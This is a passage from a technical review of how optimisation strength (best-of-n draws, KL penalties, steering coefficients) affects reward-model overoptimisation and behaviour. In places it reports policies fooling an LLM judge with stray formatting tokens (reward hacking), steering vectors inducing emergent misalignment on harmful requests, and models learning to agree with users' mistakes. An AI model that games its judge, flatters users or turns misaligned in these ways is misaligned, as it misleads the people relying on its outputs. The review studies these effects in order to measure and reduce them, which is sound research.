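The theorem also needs a condition that the paper leaves out. Suppose an answer is good (true reward 1) if its proxy reward lies between the 60th and 80th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad (true reward 0) otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability

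0.8ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 0.20 at n = 1, 0.30 at n = 3, 0.03 at n = 20 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. The true reward is bounded, yet this curve turns twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a classical result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy percentile rises. That is plausible for a reward model that is reliable up to some score and misleading above it, but researchers have to check it.

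Under this condition, the direction of the best-of-n curve at each end determines its shape. Going from one draw to two improves quality exactly when true reward correlates positively with proxy percentile over the model's ordinary answers. At very large n, the direction depends on whether true reward is rising or falling among the very highest-scoring answers. A reward model's accuracy on typical answers therefore helps predict how the curve starts, but is little help in predicting how it ends.

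In one result from Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, the curve seems to turn a second time. On one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, safe completion fell from 34% with 30 proposals to 14% with 50, then partly recovered with 75. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, so the recovery could be chance. The robot also makes many selections per attempt, while the theorem covers a single selection.

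### Finding the peak

When the curve has a peak, developers can try to stop there. In best-of-n, the only control is the number of draws. Khalaf and colleagues also consider soft best-of-n, which adds a second control, λ. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If two answers score 1 and 0, the method picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 5.

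Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which needs only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the best. Unlike n, μ can take any positive value, so the strength can change smoothly. When proxy reward is expressed as a percentile, the method's KL divergence is also within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to reach the same average proxy reward.

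HedgeTune, their procedure for choosing the setting, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards, where the true rewards might come from a stronger and more expensive judge. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles. Best-of-n returns an answer at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so the same sample can be used to estimate the average true reward at any n. HedgeTune then solves for the n at which the slope of this estimate is zero.

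A zero slope can also mark the bottom of a dip. Developers can check for this by plotting the whole estimated curve, which requires no extra labels. They need enough labels among the highest-scoring answers, though, because best-of-1,000 mostly returns answers above the 99.9th percentile. Khalaf and colleagues note that, for soft best-of-n, their guarantee doesn't apply and the calculation can be unstable.

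In their first experiment, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and deliberately made the proxy faulty by reversing its ranking of the top-scoring ones. They measured the chance of picking a summary at least 10% better than a random one. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best λ beat ordinary best-of-n on this measure by about 10% from roughly 50 draws onwards.

The second experiment used 44-million-parameter proxies trained in the ordinary way on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning n or μ found the peak, and tuning λ reached the same quality without the later fall. For a proxy that disagrees with true reward throughout, the best setting is λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

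Ordinary best-of-n is soft best-of-n with a very large λ, so soft best-of-n with a well-tuned λ should do at least about as well at the same n. Tuning λ does improve quality at large n, but a developer with the labels to tune λ could also use them to tune n and reach much the same quality with fewer draws.

### Flattening the decline

Other methods change the score to make the decline itself smaller. Yu and colleagues do this by penalising uncertainty. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and they subtract the size of its error from the proxy reward.

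The penalty has its own strength parameter, a weight that Yu and colleagues varied on grade-school mathematics problems. At weight 0 only the reward model counts, and at weight 1 only the penalty does.

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
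| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

A test at weight 0.2 alone would have made the method look nearly useless, with a gain of 1.3 points at 512 draws. At 0.8, the gain is 9.8 points. Accuracy still declines at that weight, but much less steeply, ending 1.1 points below its peak.

The last row is surprising because choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model beats using the reward model alone. Adding the reward model to the penalty made results worse on BigBench-Hard, where the penalty alone peaked at 22.9% and was still at 22.1% with 512 draws, while the combination fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on the grade-school problems, so it carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than the reward model did.

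*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably removes the decline in quality, but notes that the variant may be too conservative in practice. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method, which keeps the selected answers close to the original distribution and so also rejects unusual answers that are better.

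Soft selection helped only modestly in robotics. Khattar and colleagues fixed the number of proposals at 75 and tried four values of the softness setting under three kinds of simulator error. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best value raised the safe completion rate from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the arm responded too strongly, the rate rose from 47.8% to 52.2%, and with noise in the predicted object positions, it rose from 44.5% to 45.8%. The robot's unaided rate was 43.8%. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so the margin of error is about three or four percentage points. The true gains are probably smaller than reported, because each improved rate is the best of several noisy results. No single value was best for all three errors.

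They also tried changing the weights on safety and progress in the score. On the tasks with simulated human hands where quality had fallen most clearly, soft selection from 75 proposals completed 86% of attempts safely with the new weights, compared with 68% with the original ones. Over all 57 held-out tasks, the same change gained only 1.6 points. For the arm that responded too weakly, it made both safety and completion worse.

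### Why two settings are not enough

Khalaf and colleagues include an artificial example whose curve has an exact formula. Proxy reward x runs evenly from 0 to 1, and true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), so it climbs until x is about 0.92 and then drops to zero. With true reward scaled to a maximum of 1, best-of-n gives these averages:

| n | 1 | 4 | 13 | 39 | 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
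| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A team that compares 4 draws with 13 will report that more draws help, one that compares 13 with 39 will report that more draws hurt, and one that compares 4 with 39 will find no effect.

Comparing quality at two settings rules out only one of the four shapes. If quality is higher at the stronger setting, the curve may rise throughout, recover from a dip, or have a peak, possibly at a strength below the stronger setting. If quality is lower at the stronger setting, the comparison rules out only a steady rise. If quality at a third setting between the two is clearly higher than at both ends, a curve with at most one turn must have a peak. If quality rises across all three settings, there may still be a peak just before the last setting or anywhere beyond it.

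## Does a KL penalty improve the trade-off or only pick a point on it?

Stopping at the peak requires some measure of true quality, which developers often lack during training. The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is the KL penalty, which needs no such measure. Training maximises average proxy reward minus the penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Raising β keeps the policy π closer to the reference copy π_ref, and lowering it leaves more freedom to pursue proxy reward.

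The best policy for a given β has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO and its variants:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Soft best-of-n weights answers in the same way, with λ in place of 1/β. Suppose the reference copy gives two answers equally often, with proxy rewards of 1 and 0. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward then has a KL divergence from the reference copy of 0.11 nats at β = 1, 0.33 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.65 nats at β = 0.2.

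For a given β, the policy that maximises the penalised objective earns the most proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, because any policy that earned more at the same divergence would score higher on the objective. If training always reached this optimum, changing β would only move the policy along one fixed curve. This argument doesn't cover a policy trained without the penalty and stopped early at the same KL divergence, which may differ in true quality from the penalised one.

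### The early-stopping result

Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL weights. At a given KL divergence, a larger penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. The unpenalised run kept moving away from the starting policy, while runs with heavier penalties settled at some distance from it. Their final gold reward was about what the unpenalised run had at the same distance. The team described the effect as akin to early stopping.

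They also warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training process. A reader later asked online whether they had quantified the equivalence. The team replied that the curves overlapped, so early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier, and that they were less confident in this result than in the paper's others. The reader also asked whether a penalised policy and an early-stopped one at the same distance had learned similar behaviour, but they had no data on that.

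The unpenalised run was still partly constrained, because its training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. This slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concluded from the 2022 result that it probably doesn't matter whether developers use a KL penalty or stop training at a KL threshold, as long as they do one of them. A penalty may still be more convenient, because the run settles by itself and nobody has to choose the right moment to stop. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note, and the target is then the real strength parameter.

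Neither approach corrects the reward model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not the direction of the change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and notes that some recent large training runs omit it.

### How a single comparison can flatter the penalty

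Suppose gold reward follows the reinforcement learning formula from 2022, R = d(1 − 0.5 ln d), whatever the KL weight. The coefficients are invented. Three runs end at different distances:

| Run | KL divergence at the end (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 36 | 0.62 |
| Moderate penalty | 9 | 1.35 |
| Heavy penalty | 1 | 1.00 |

The unpenalised run also had a gold reward of 1.35 when it passed 9 nats, so saving that checkpoint would have achieved the same result as the penalty. A paper that compared only the first two final models would report that the penalty more than doubled true quality.

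In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with and without a penalty, using another language model to judge the answers. Accuracy started at 37.5% and ended at 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. Early stopping would probably have closed a good deal of this gap, but it is unclear how much. In the matching run with a smaller model, accuracy peaked early, then fell as the policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags.

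When a simple rule, rather than a judge, checked the answers, the KL penalty did not help. The larger model reached 72.4% with the penalty and 72.9% without it, and the smaller model reached 44.2% with it and 52.1% without it. When a reward is hard to exploit, the penalty has little to prevent but still restricts learning.

### Penalties and early stopping combined

Ackermann and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which every method could stop early. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers.

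| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone at every size, by 4 to 9 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence against reading the 2022 result as a general rule. It isn't conclusive, because the team tried several strengths for each penalty, while the unpenalised method had no such setting to tune. They also used the win rate on training prompts to choose when to stop, which may miss the true peak.

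The training algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, so their method lacked PPO's restraint on moving away from a recent policy. An explicit KL penalty may help more when nothing else slows the policy's change. No experiment has tested this explanation.

Gradient regularisation did best at all three sizes. It penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards regions where small changes to its weights barely affect the proxy reward. The idea is that exploitable errors tend to be narrow spikes in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also favour a broad region where the reward model is consistently wrong.

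### Moving the reference copy

The resets in the table replace the reference copy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this is only another way to weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the answer probabilities by exp(r/β), so the best policy after i rounds is the same as with a fixed reference copy and weight β/i.

In practice, resets improved the trade-off. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to score the summaries. They plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy for a range of fixed penalty weights, and none matched the runs with resets. The gold model scored summaries from the reset version above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a tuned fixed penalty. Resets raised this win rate by 8 and 16 points for two other models and lowered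 it by half a point for a fourth. Resets need many more training steps, so the comparison did not hold computation fixed.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, let the reference move continuously. Their dual-KL objective penalises distance from both the starting policy π₀ and the recent policy π_t:

β · [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)]

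Combining a KL penalty towards the starting policy π₀ with one towards the current policy π_t is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two, proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). The blend changes as the policy learns, and a larger α keeps it closer to the starting policy.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful earned an average reward of 9.07 with ordinary PPO, and 9.52 and 9.58 with two versions of PPO that used a dual-KL objective. When β was varied, both dual-KL versions also earned more reward than ordinary PPO at the same KL divergence.

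The dual-KL versions also used three times PPO's learning rate and made one pass over each batch, where PPO made four. Their weight on distance from the starting policy, α times β, was 0.006 in one version and 0.009 in the other, compared with 0.03 for PPO. The most serious problem is that the model that scored the results had also supplied the training reward. The plot therefore shows proxy reward against KL divergence, and in 2022 an ordinary penalty improved that curve without improving gold reward.

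The horizontal axis is also a problem for He et al.'s main method, DAR, which replaces reinforcement learning with weighted supervised training. They plotted the blended divergence with α = 0.1, which gives distance from the starting policy only a tenth of the weight. A policy 20 nats from the starting policy and 1 nat from the recent policy would be plotted at 2.9, while a rival equally far from the starting policy would be plotted at 20.

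Their win rates are better evidence, since GPT-4-Turbo, which had no part in training, judged each method at its best checkpoint. DAR beat the starting model on 98.3% of summaries, compared with 83.0% for the strongest rival method. The lead was much smaller on helpfulness (93.2% against 91.5%), and on harmlessness the difference was within the margin of error (85.8% against 85.5%). DAR seems to be a better method for some tasks, but the plots don't show how much better its trade-off is. Training still needed some constraint to keep the model near the starting policy, because with α = 0 the model wrote needlessly long answers and failed to end 8% of them.

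Changing the algorithm doesn't always move the curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty for PPO and a new algorithm on two datasets, and the two algorithms had nearly the same curves of proxy reward against KL divergence.

### Applying the penalty only where change is unwanted

In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used a KL penalty for a different purpose in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated topics too. They wanted the model to learn the narrow behaviour but stay well behaved elsewhere, as a test case for training that is useful in one setting and risky in others. They compared seven ways of using about 300 examples of good behaviour.

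Simply mixing the examples into the training data did not improve general behaviour. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned the task less well. A KL penalty and a DPO term improved the trade-off between the two goals the most.

This penalty covered only the 300 examples, so the model could still change on medical questions. The penalty in the 2022 experiments applied to the same prompts the policy was learning from. The two findings are compatible because a penalty can improve a trade-off when it adds information about where the model should stay the same.

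The comparison used the same model and task data throughout. The DPO term had the same total number of examples, but they came in pairs, so it also had bad answers to learn from. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further, so the ranking might depend on training length. One commenter was surprised that the penalty did so much better than mixing, because the two should be similar if the original model wrote the example answers.

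In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a smaller model, Gemma-2b-it, to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user was never wrong. The model became more likely to agree with users' mistakes. The KL penalty again looked promising, but the best point on the plot came from a method that removes any part of a training update that would affect the good examples. That method has no obvious strength parameter, so it appears as a single point. The margins of error were wide even with six runs, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

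### KL divergence as a horizontal axis

KL divergence works reasonably well for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing different methods. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the one before, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore used far more KL divergence for the same gain in gold reward, and moved further from the starting policy before overoptimising.

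Some of this divergence has nothing to do with reward. If a model opens half its answers with "Sure" and training makes it open all of them that way, the divergence rises by 0.69 nats with no change in quality.

A change that affects only a few prompts can matter a great deal yet add little to the average KL divergence. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a particular weapon, and the starting model complies with one in 1,000 of those requests. If training makes it comply every time, the divergence on those prompts is 6.9 nats, counting only complying and refusing as outcomes, but the average over all prompts is 0.0007 nats if nothing else changes.

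Proxy reward is one alternative to KL as the axis. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and later reached a higher peak. This axis only works for methods that optimise the same reward model, which rules out DPO. The choice of axis can also change how a KL penalty looks. Before the peak, penalised runs look the same as unpenalised runs on a KL axis but worse on a proxy-reward axis, because they had more proxy reward at the same gold reward.

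Developers pay for computation. Gradient regularisation, for instance, raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step was only about 1% slower. Comparing the cost of training with that of best-of-n is harder, because training happens once while best-of-n adds computation to every request. Which is cheaper depends on how many requests the model will serve, and neither cost shows how much the model's behaviour has changed.

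Measured side effects, such as over-refusal or lost accuracy, are closest to what users experience. They are the best choice for most safety comparisons, but they cover only the effects someone thought to test. KL divergence can register changes nobody was looking for, so it is worth reporting too.

### Does the curve depend on the path?

People who plot a strength curve normally assume that each value of β leads to one result. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reports that this may not hold for DPO. Pollanen trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1, starting from a fresh copy each time, then used fourteen short test questions to measure how much more probable the right answer was than the wrong one under each model.

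Mistral-7B's average logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and slightly negative at 0.009. A coarse sweep could easily miss this band, and near its edges, repeating a run with a different random seed could change the sign. However, the average covers only three questions. At β = 0.010 it was +0.04, from scores of +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so the sharp change is a small average crossing zero. Qwen 1.5 changed smoothly over the same range.

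Developers may choose β by the preference margin, which DPO optimises and which measures how strongly the trained model favours the preferred answers. In Llama 2, this margin had a correlation of −0.91 with the logic score across the 13 values of β, so the β with the best margin would tend to have the worst logic score. In Mistral, the correlation was +0.27. Pollanen describes Llama's logic as frozen throughout the sweep, so the strong correlation may reflect very small changes.

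The test of path dependence compared two ways of reaching β = 0.01. One set of Mistral models trained at 0.01 for 200 steps, and another trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for 200 more. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second, which also scored lower on following a required format. Pollanen concludes that lowering β does not undo the damage a high β causes.

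The experiment doesn't support such a specific conclusion, because the longer route had twice as much training and wasn't compared with 400 steps at 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO models can get worse simply from training longer. Pollanen also treats a larger β as stronger optimisation pressure, but the usual reading is that a larger β holds the model closer to the reference copy. On that reading, the models that did worse started with the more cautious setting.

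Variation between runs is another concern. At β = 0.01, Mistral's score for resisting false claims was +1.25 in the main sweep but averaged −0.75 on the direct route, which used the same β and number of steps. This 2-point difference is about twice the difference between the two routes.

Resetting the reference model should in theory be equivalent to using a smaller β, but no fixed β matched the results. This is stronger evidence that the training path matters. If it does, β alone does not identify an operating point, and researchers would also have to report how long they trained, whether β or the reference model changed during training, and whether each run began from a fresh model. A sweep that lowers β partway through a single run could produce a different curve from one that trains a new model at every value.

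## How does behaviour change as a steering vector is made stronger?

Steering avoids the problem of training paths, because developers can change the coefficient from one request to the next without training anything. This makes the curve fairly easy to measure. However, the behaviour that steering aims for can rise and then fall as the coefficient increases, and the useful range of coefficients can differ between chat and other uses of the same model.

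### From contrasting examples to a vector

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Steering changes this list. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the following method to steer a model towards a quality such as joy.

1. A language model writes 500 joyful texts and 500 texts that express the opposite. In a variant, the second set is whatever the model being steered writes from an empty prompt.
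2. The model being steered processes each text, and the researchers record its residual stream at one layer, averaged over the tokens.
3. They average these records over each set and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector v.
4. When a user's prompt arrives, they add αv to the residual stream of every prompt token at that layer.
5. The remaining layers run as usual and produce the probabilities of the next token.

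If the residual stream had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for joyful texts and (1, 1) for the others, the steering vector v would be the difference, (3, 0). Steering with α = 2 would add 6 to the first number and leave the second unchanged. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts share, but if the joyful texts were also longer, v would partly encode length.

The coefficient has no common scale, because its effect depends on the length of v relative to the model's activations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) rescale v so that α = 1 corresponds to the average gap between the two sets of examples. Many papers don't rescale v, so useful coefficients can be below 10 for one model and above 1,000 for another.

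A wide gap between the examples doesn't mean a vector will work well. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, extracted vectors for 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits, and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the size of the gap and how strongly steering brought out the behaviour.

### The theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of α in a simplified model. Each concept is a separate set of words, and the model has learned the word probabilities in its training data perfectly. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of word z after joyful contexts minus its average after the contrasting ones. Their definitions then imply that steering changes the probability p(z) of each word to

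p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with M in place of the reward and α in place of 1/β. As an invented example, suppose the next word can be "wooden", "glad" or "ecstatic", with starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and M values of 0, 2 and 3.

| α | "wooden" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
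| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% | 1.87 |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | 99% | 4.14 |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 100% | 9.40 |

The probability of the whole concept (both joy words combined) follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near 100%. A single word, however, gains probability only while its M is above the current average of M, and that average rises with α. "Glad" therefore peaks and declines, as most words do, while "ecstatic", which has the highest M, rises throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove both patterns, and also that words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it. By α = 5, the model produces a joy word almost every time, but that word is nearly always "ecstatic".

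The last column is the rise in cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small α it is approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the words the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, so the loss starts out quadratic. In the example, α = 0.1 costs 0.002 nats and α = 0.2 costs 0.009, about four times as much, while the joy words gain about 2 and 4.5 percentage points. Weak steering is therefore cheap for what it achieves. The approximation soon fails, and at α = 2 the true cost is more than twice the quadratic estimate.

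Real transformers, the networks behind current language models, also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before the output layer. When α is very large, αv is much larger than everything that came from the prompt, and only the direction of v remains after rescaling. The output probabilities then approach the same fixed values for every prompt, and the loss levels off instead of continuing to rise. At α = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "ecstatic" for the joy vector, and "algebra" and "geometric" for the mathematics vector.

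Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven language models with vectors for 12 concepts. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and flattened at the extremes, as expected. Another language model judged whether each concept was present in sampled answers, and plotting its judgements against α gave mostly S-shaped curves. In the exceptions, a punctuation mark sometimes became the most likely next token, and the output degenerated before the concept dominated. The simplified model leaves out this failure.

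They suggest choosing α in two steps. Developers first find the largest coefficient at which the model still works, meaning that its probability isn't concentrated on a few tokens and its output still depends on the prompt. Below that coefficient, they pick the α that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss in quality within a set limit. With a limit of 0.5 nats, they would choose α = 1 from the values in the table. This rule narrows the range, but developers still have to search within it, and the best α varies between prompts.

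### When few bad answers mean a broken model

The target behaviour itself often declines at high strength. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20 and had a judge model score the answers. Expression of the target trait peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout the range. Only a minority of traits, mostly matters of formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering. These results are compatible with the S-shaped curve because that curve describes word probabilities, while the judge scored whole answers, which express no trait once they are garbled.

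The decline can make a harmful change look harmless. Models trained on insecure code can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied a vector that makes a model behave worse. The vector is the average difference in activations between a model with emergent misalignment and the original model, Qwen3.5-27B. They added it to the original model at five strengths and tested each with 313 harmful requests. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful and scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

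The number of misaligned answers rose from one at α = 1 to 27 at α = 2 and 117 at α = 2.5, then fell to 40 at α = 3 and none at α = 5. It fell because the model lost coherence, not because it became safe again. All 313 answers were coherent at α = 1, but only 63 were at α = 3 and four at α = 5, where mean coherence had fallen from 94 to 4. One answer at α = 5 consisted of stray formatting markers. At α = 3, 40 of the 63 coherent answers were misaligned, so the model usually misbehaved when it could still write properly. A team that tested only α = 1 and α = 5 would have found one misaligned answer in 626.

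The same mistake would make a vector meant to improve safety look more effective than it is. A collapsed model gives no usable answer to a harmful request, and a count of harmful answers alone would record this as a success. Measuring coherence as well distinguishes a collapsed model from a working one that gives no harmful answers. As a control, Cao and colleagues made a vector from a model trained on secure code. At α = 3, the steered model gave no harmful answers to the same 313 requests, and all 313 answers were coherent, so the model had not collapsed.

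The paper's main comparison used a steering coefficient of α = 3 for all six models, and the share of requests that got misaligned answers ranged from 11% (Gemma3-12B) to 58% (Qwen2.5-32B). These figures can't show which model is most susceptible, because α = 3 may fall before the peak in one model and after it in another. Even within one model, α alone doesn't determine the steering strength. In Qwen3.5-27B, α = 3 gave 40 misaligned answers when applied to the first 16 layers and 105 when applied four layers further on.

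### The same coefficient in chat and in an agent

Researchers mostly calibrate steering on single chat questions, but developers also use the steered models as agents, which work in a loop, call tools and read long transcripts. A common way to describe the change is a gain ratio, the effect of steering in the agent setting divided by its effect in chat at the same coefficient:

T = Δ_agent / Δ_chat

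An earlier paper by the independent researcher Lucas Pinto reported a ratio, T, for each model, measured at a single coefficient, or dose. A model with T above 1 seems to amplify steering when it works as an agent, and one with T below 1 seems to weaken it. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, then measured whole curves both in and outside the agent setting and found that T reflects the dose as much as the model.

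The new study covers six open models and two steering directions, labelled "induce" and "bypass". It tested eight combinations of model and direction, which Pinto calls cells. Each cell had about 200 test items and at least five doses covering a fourfold range or more. Five cells qualified for the gain-ratio test, and in all five the ratio was above 1 at one dose and below 1 at another.

A sideways shift of the curve is enough to cause this. Suppose the behaviour follows the same S-shaped curve in both settings, 1/(1 + e^(m − α)), with its midpoint m at 4 in chat and 2 in the agent. The effect of steering is the increase over the unsteered level.

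| Dose α | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 points | 38 points | 3.8 |
| 4 | 48 points | 76 points | 1.6 |
| 6 | 86 points | 86 points | 1.0 |
| 8 | 96 points | 88 points | 0.9 |

At low doses the agent's curve has already started to climb and the chat curve has not, so the ratio is large. At high doses both curves approach 100%, but the agent's has less room to rise because the agent showed more of the behaviour before steering, so the ratio ends below 1. If the agent's curve were shifted the other way, the ratio would start below 1 and end above it.

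Pinto proposes reporting the half-effect dose instead, the coefficient at the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to all the doses. The difference in half-effect dose between chat and agent settings measures how far the curve has moved. The last column of this table is the agent's half-effect dose divided by the one in chat.

| Model and direction | Gain ratio as the dose rose | Half-effect dose, chat | Half-effect dose, agent | Agent ÷ chat |
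|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 0.07 to 1.11 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 3.88 to 0.59 | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 2.61 to 0.87 | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 10.05 to 0.84 | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 2.01 to 0.91 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | not scored | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

Llama needed a higher dose as an agent than in chat, while OLMo, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed lower ones. The small change in Qwen2.5-3B is within the margin of error. A developer who used the chat coefficient of 17 for a Qwen2.5-7B agent would apply nearly three times the agent's half-effect dose, and might push the model towards collapse. Using Llama's chat coefficient for a Llama agent would give less than half the effect.

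The gain ratio can hide this difference completely. It was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B in the induce direction at a dose of 53. The two models' curves had moved in opposite directions, but these ratios alone would suggest that the setting had little effect on either model.

The evidence that half-effect doses shift in opposite directions is weaker than the evidence against the gain ratio. Llama is the only model whose half-effect dose rose. Its shift was +1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.3, but the interval includes zero under a stricter rule that drops doses above a validity ceiling. Pinto points out that the study's admission rules made upward shifts harder to observe, so their rarity here is weak evidence that they are uncommon in general. Without Llama, the gain ratio still crosses 1 in all four remaining cells.

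Shifting the curve sideways fitted the data better than changing its height in all five cells, but a single shift didn't fully describe the change in three of them, because the lower part of the curve moved by a different amount from the upper part.

Pinto found no shortcut for predicting the shift. Activations were 9 to 14% smaller in the agent setting, which changes the relative size of αv, but they were smaller in every cell, so this cannot explain why Llama moved the other way. Another predictor had ranked the first five models perfectly, but when Pinto used it to forecast, before the test, that Gemma's half-effect dose would rise, the dose fell by 38%. For now, developers have to measure the curve in the setting where they will use the model.

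### A large shift that came from collapsed output

The largest upward shift in the study was a curve-fitting error. For OLMo-2-7B in the induce direction, the fitted half-effect dose rose by 20.4, from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent setting. In the agent setting, the behaviour had reached 99.5% at a dose of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43. Most of the output was incoherent at both doses, with 23% of answers coherent at 30 and 1% at 43. The procedure fitted a descending curve to this drop and placed the curve's midpoint between the two doses.

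Estimating the shift from where the measured points first crossed the halfway level gave −3.6 instead, which has the opposite sign. Pinto excluded the cell from all conclusions and didn't adopt the second number as a correction, because the two methods disagree too much to trust either. A validity check that Pinto had set beforehand, for other reasons, had already flagged the cell. Excluding it removed the strongest apparent support for the claim that shifts go both ways.

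The reliability of the half-effect dose therefore depends on the range of doses used in the fit. The range must extend far enough to show the plateau, but including doses beyond the collapse can produce a precise but meaningless midpoint.

### How benchmarks choose the coefficient

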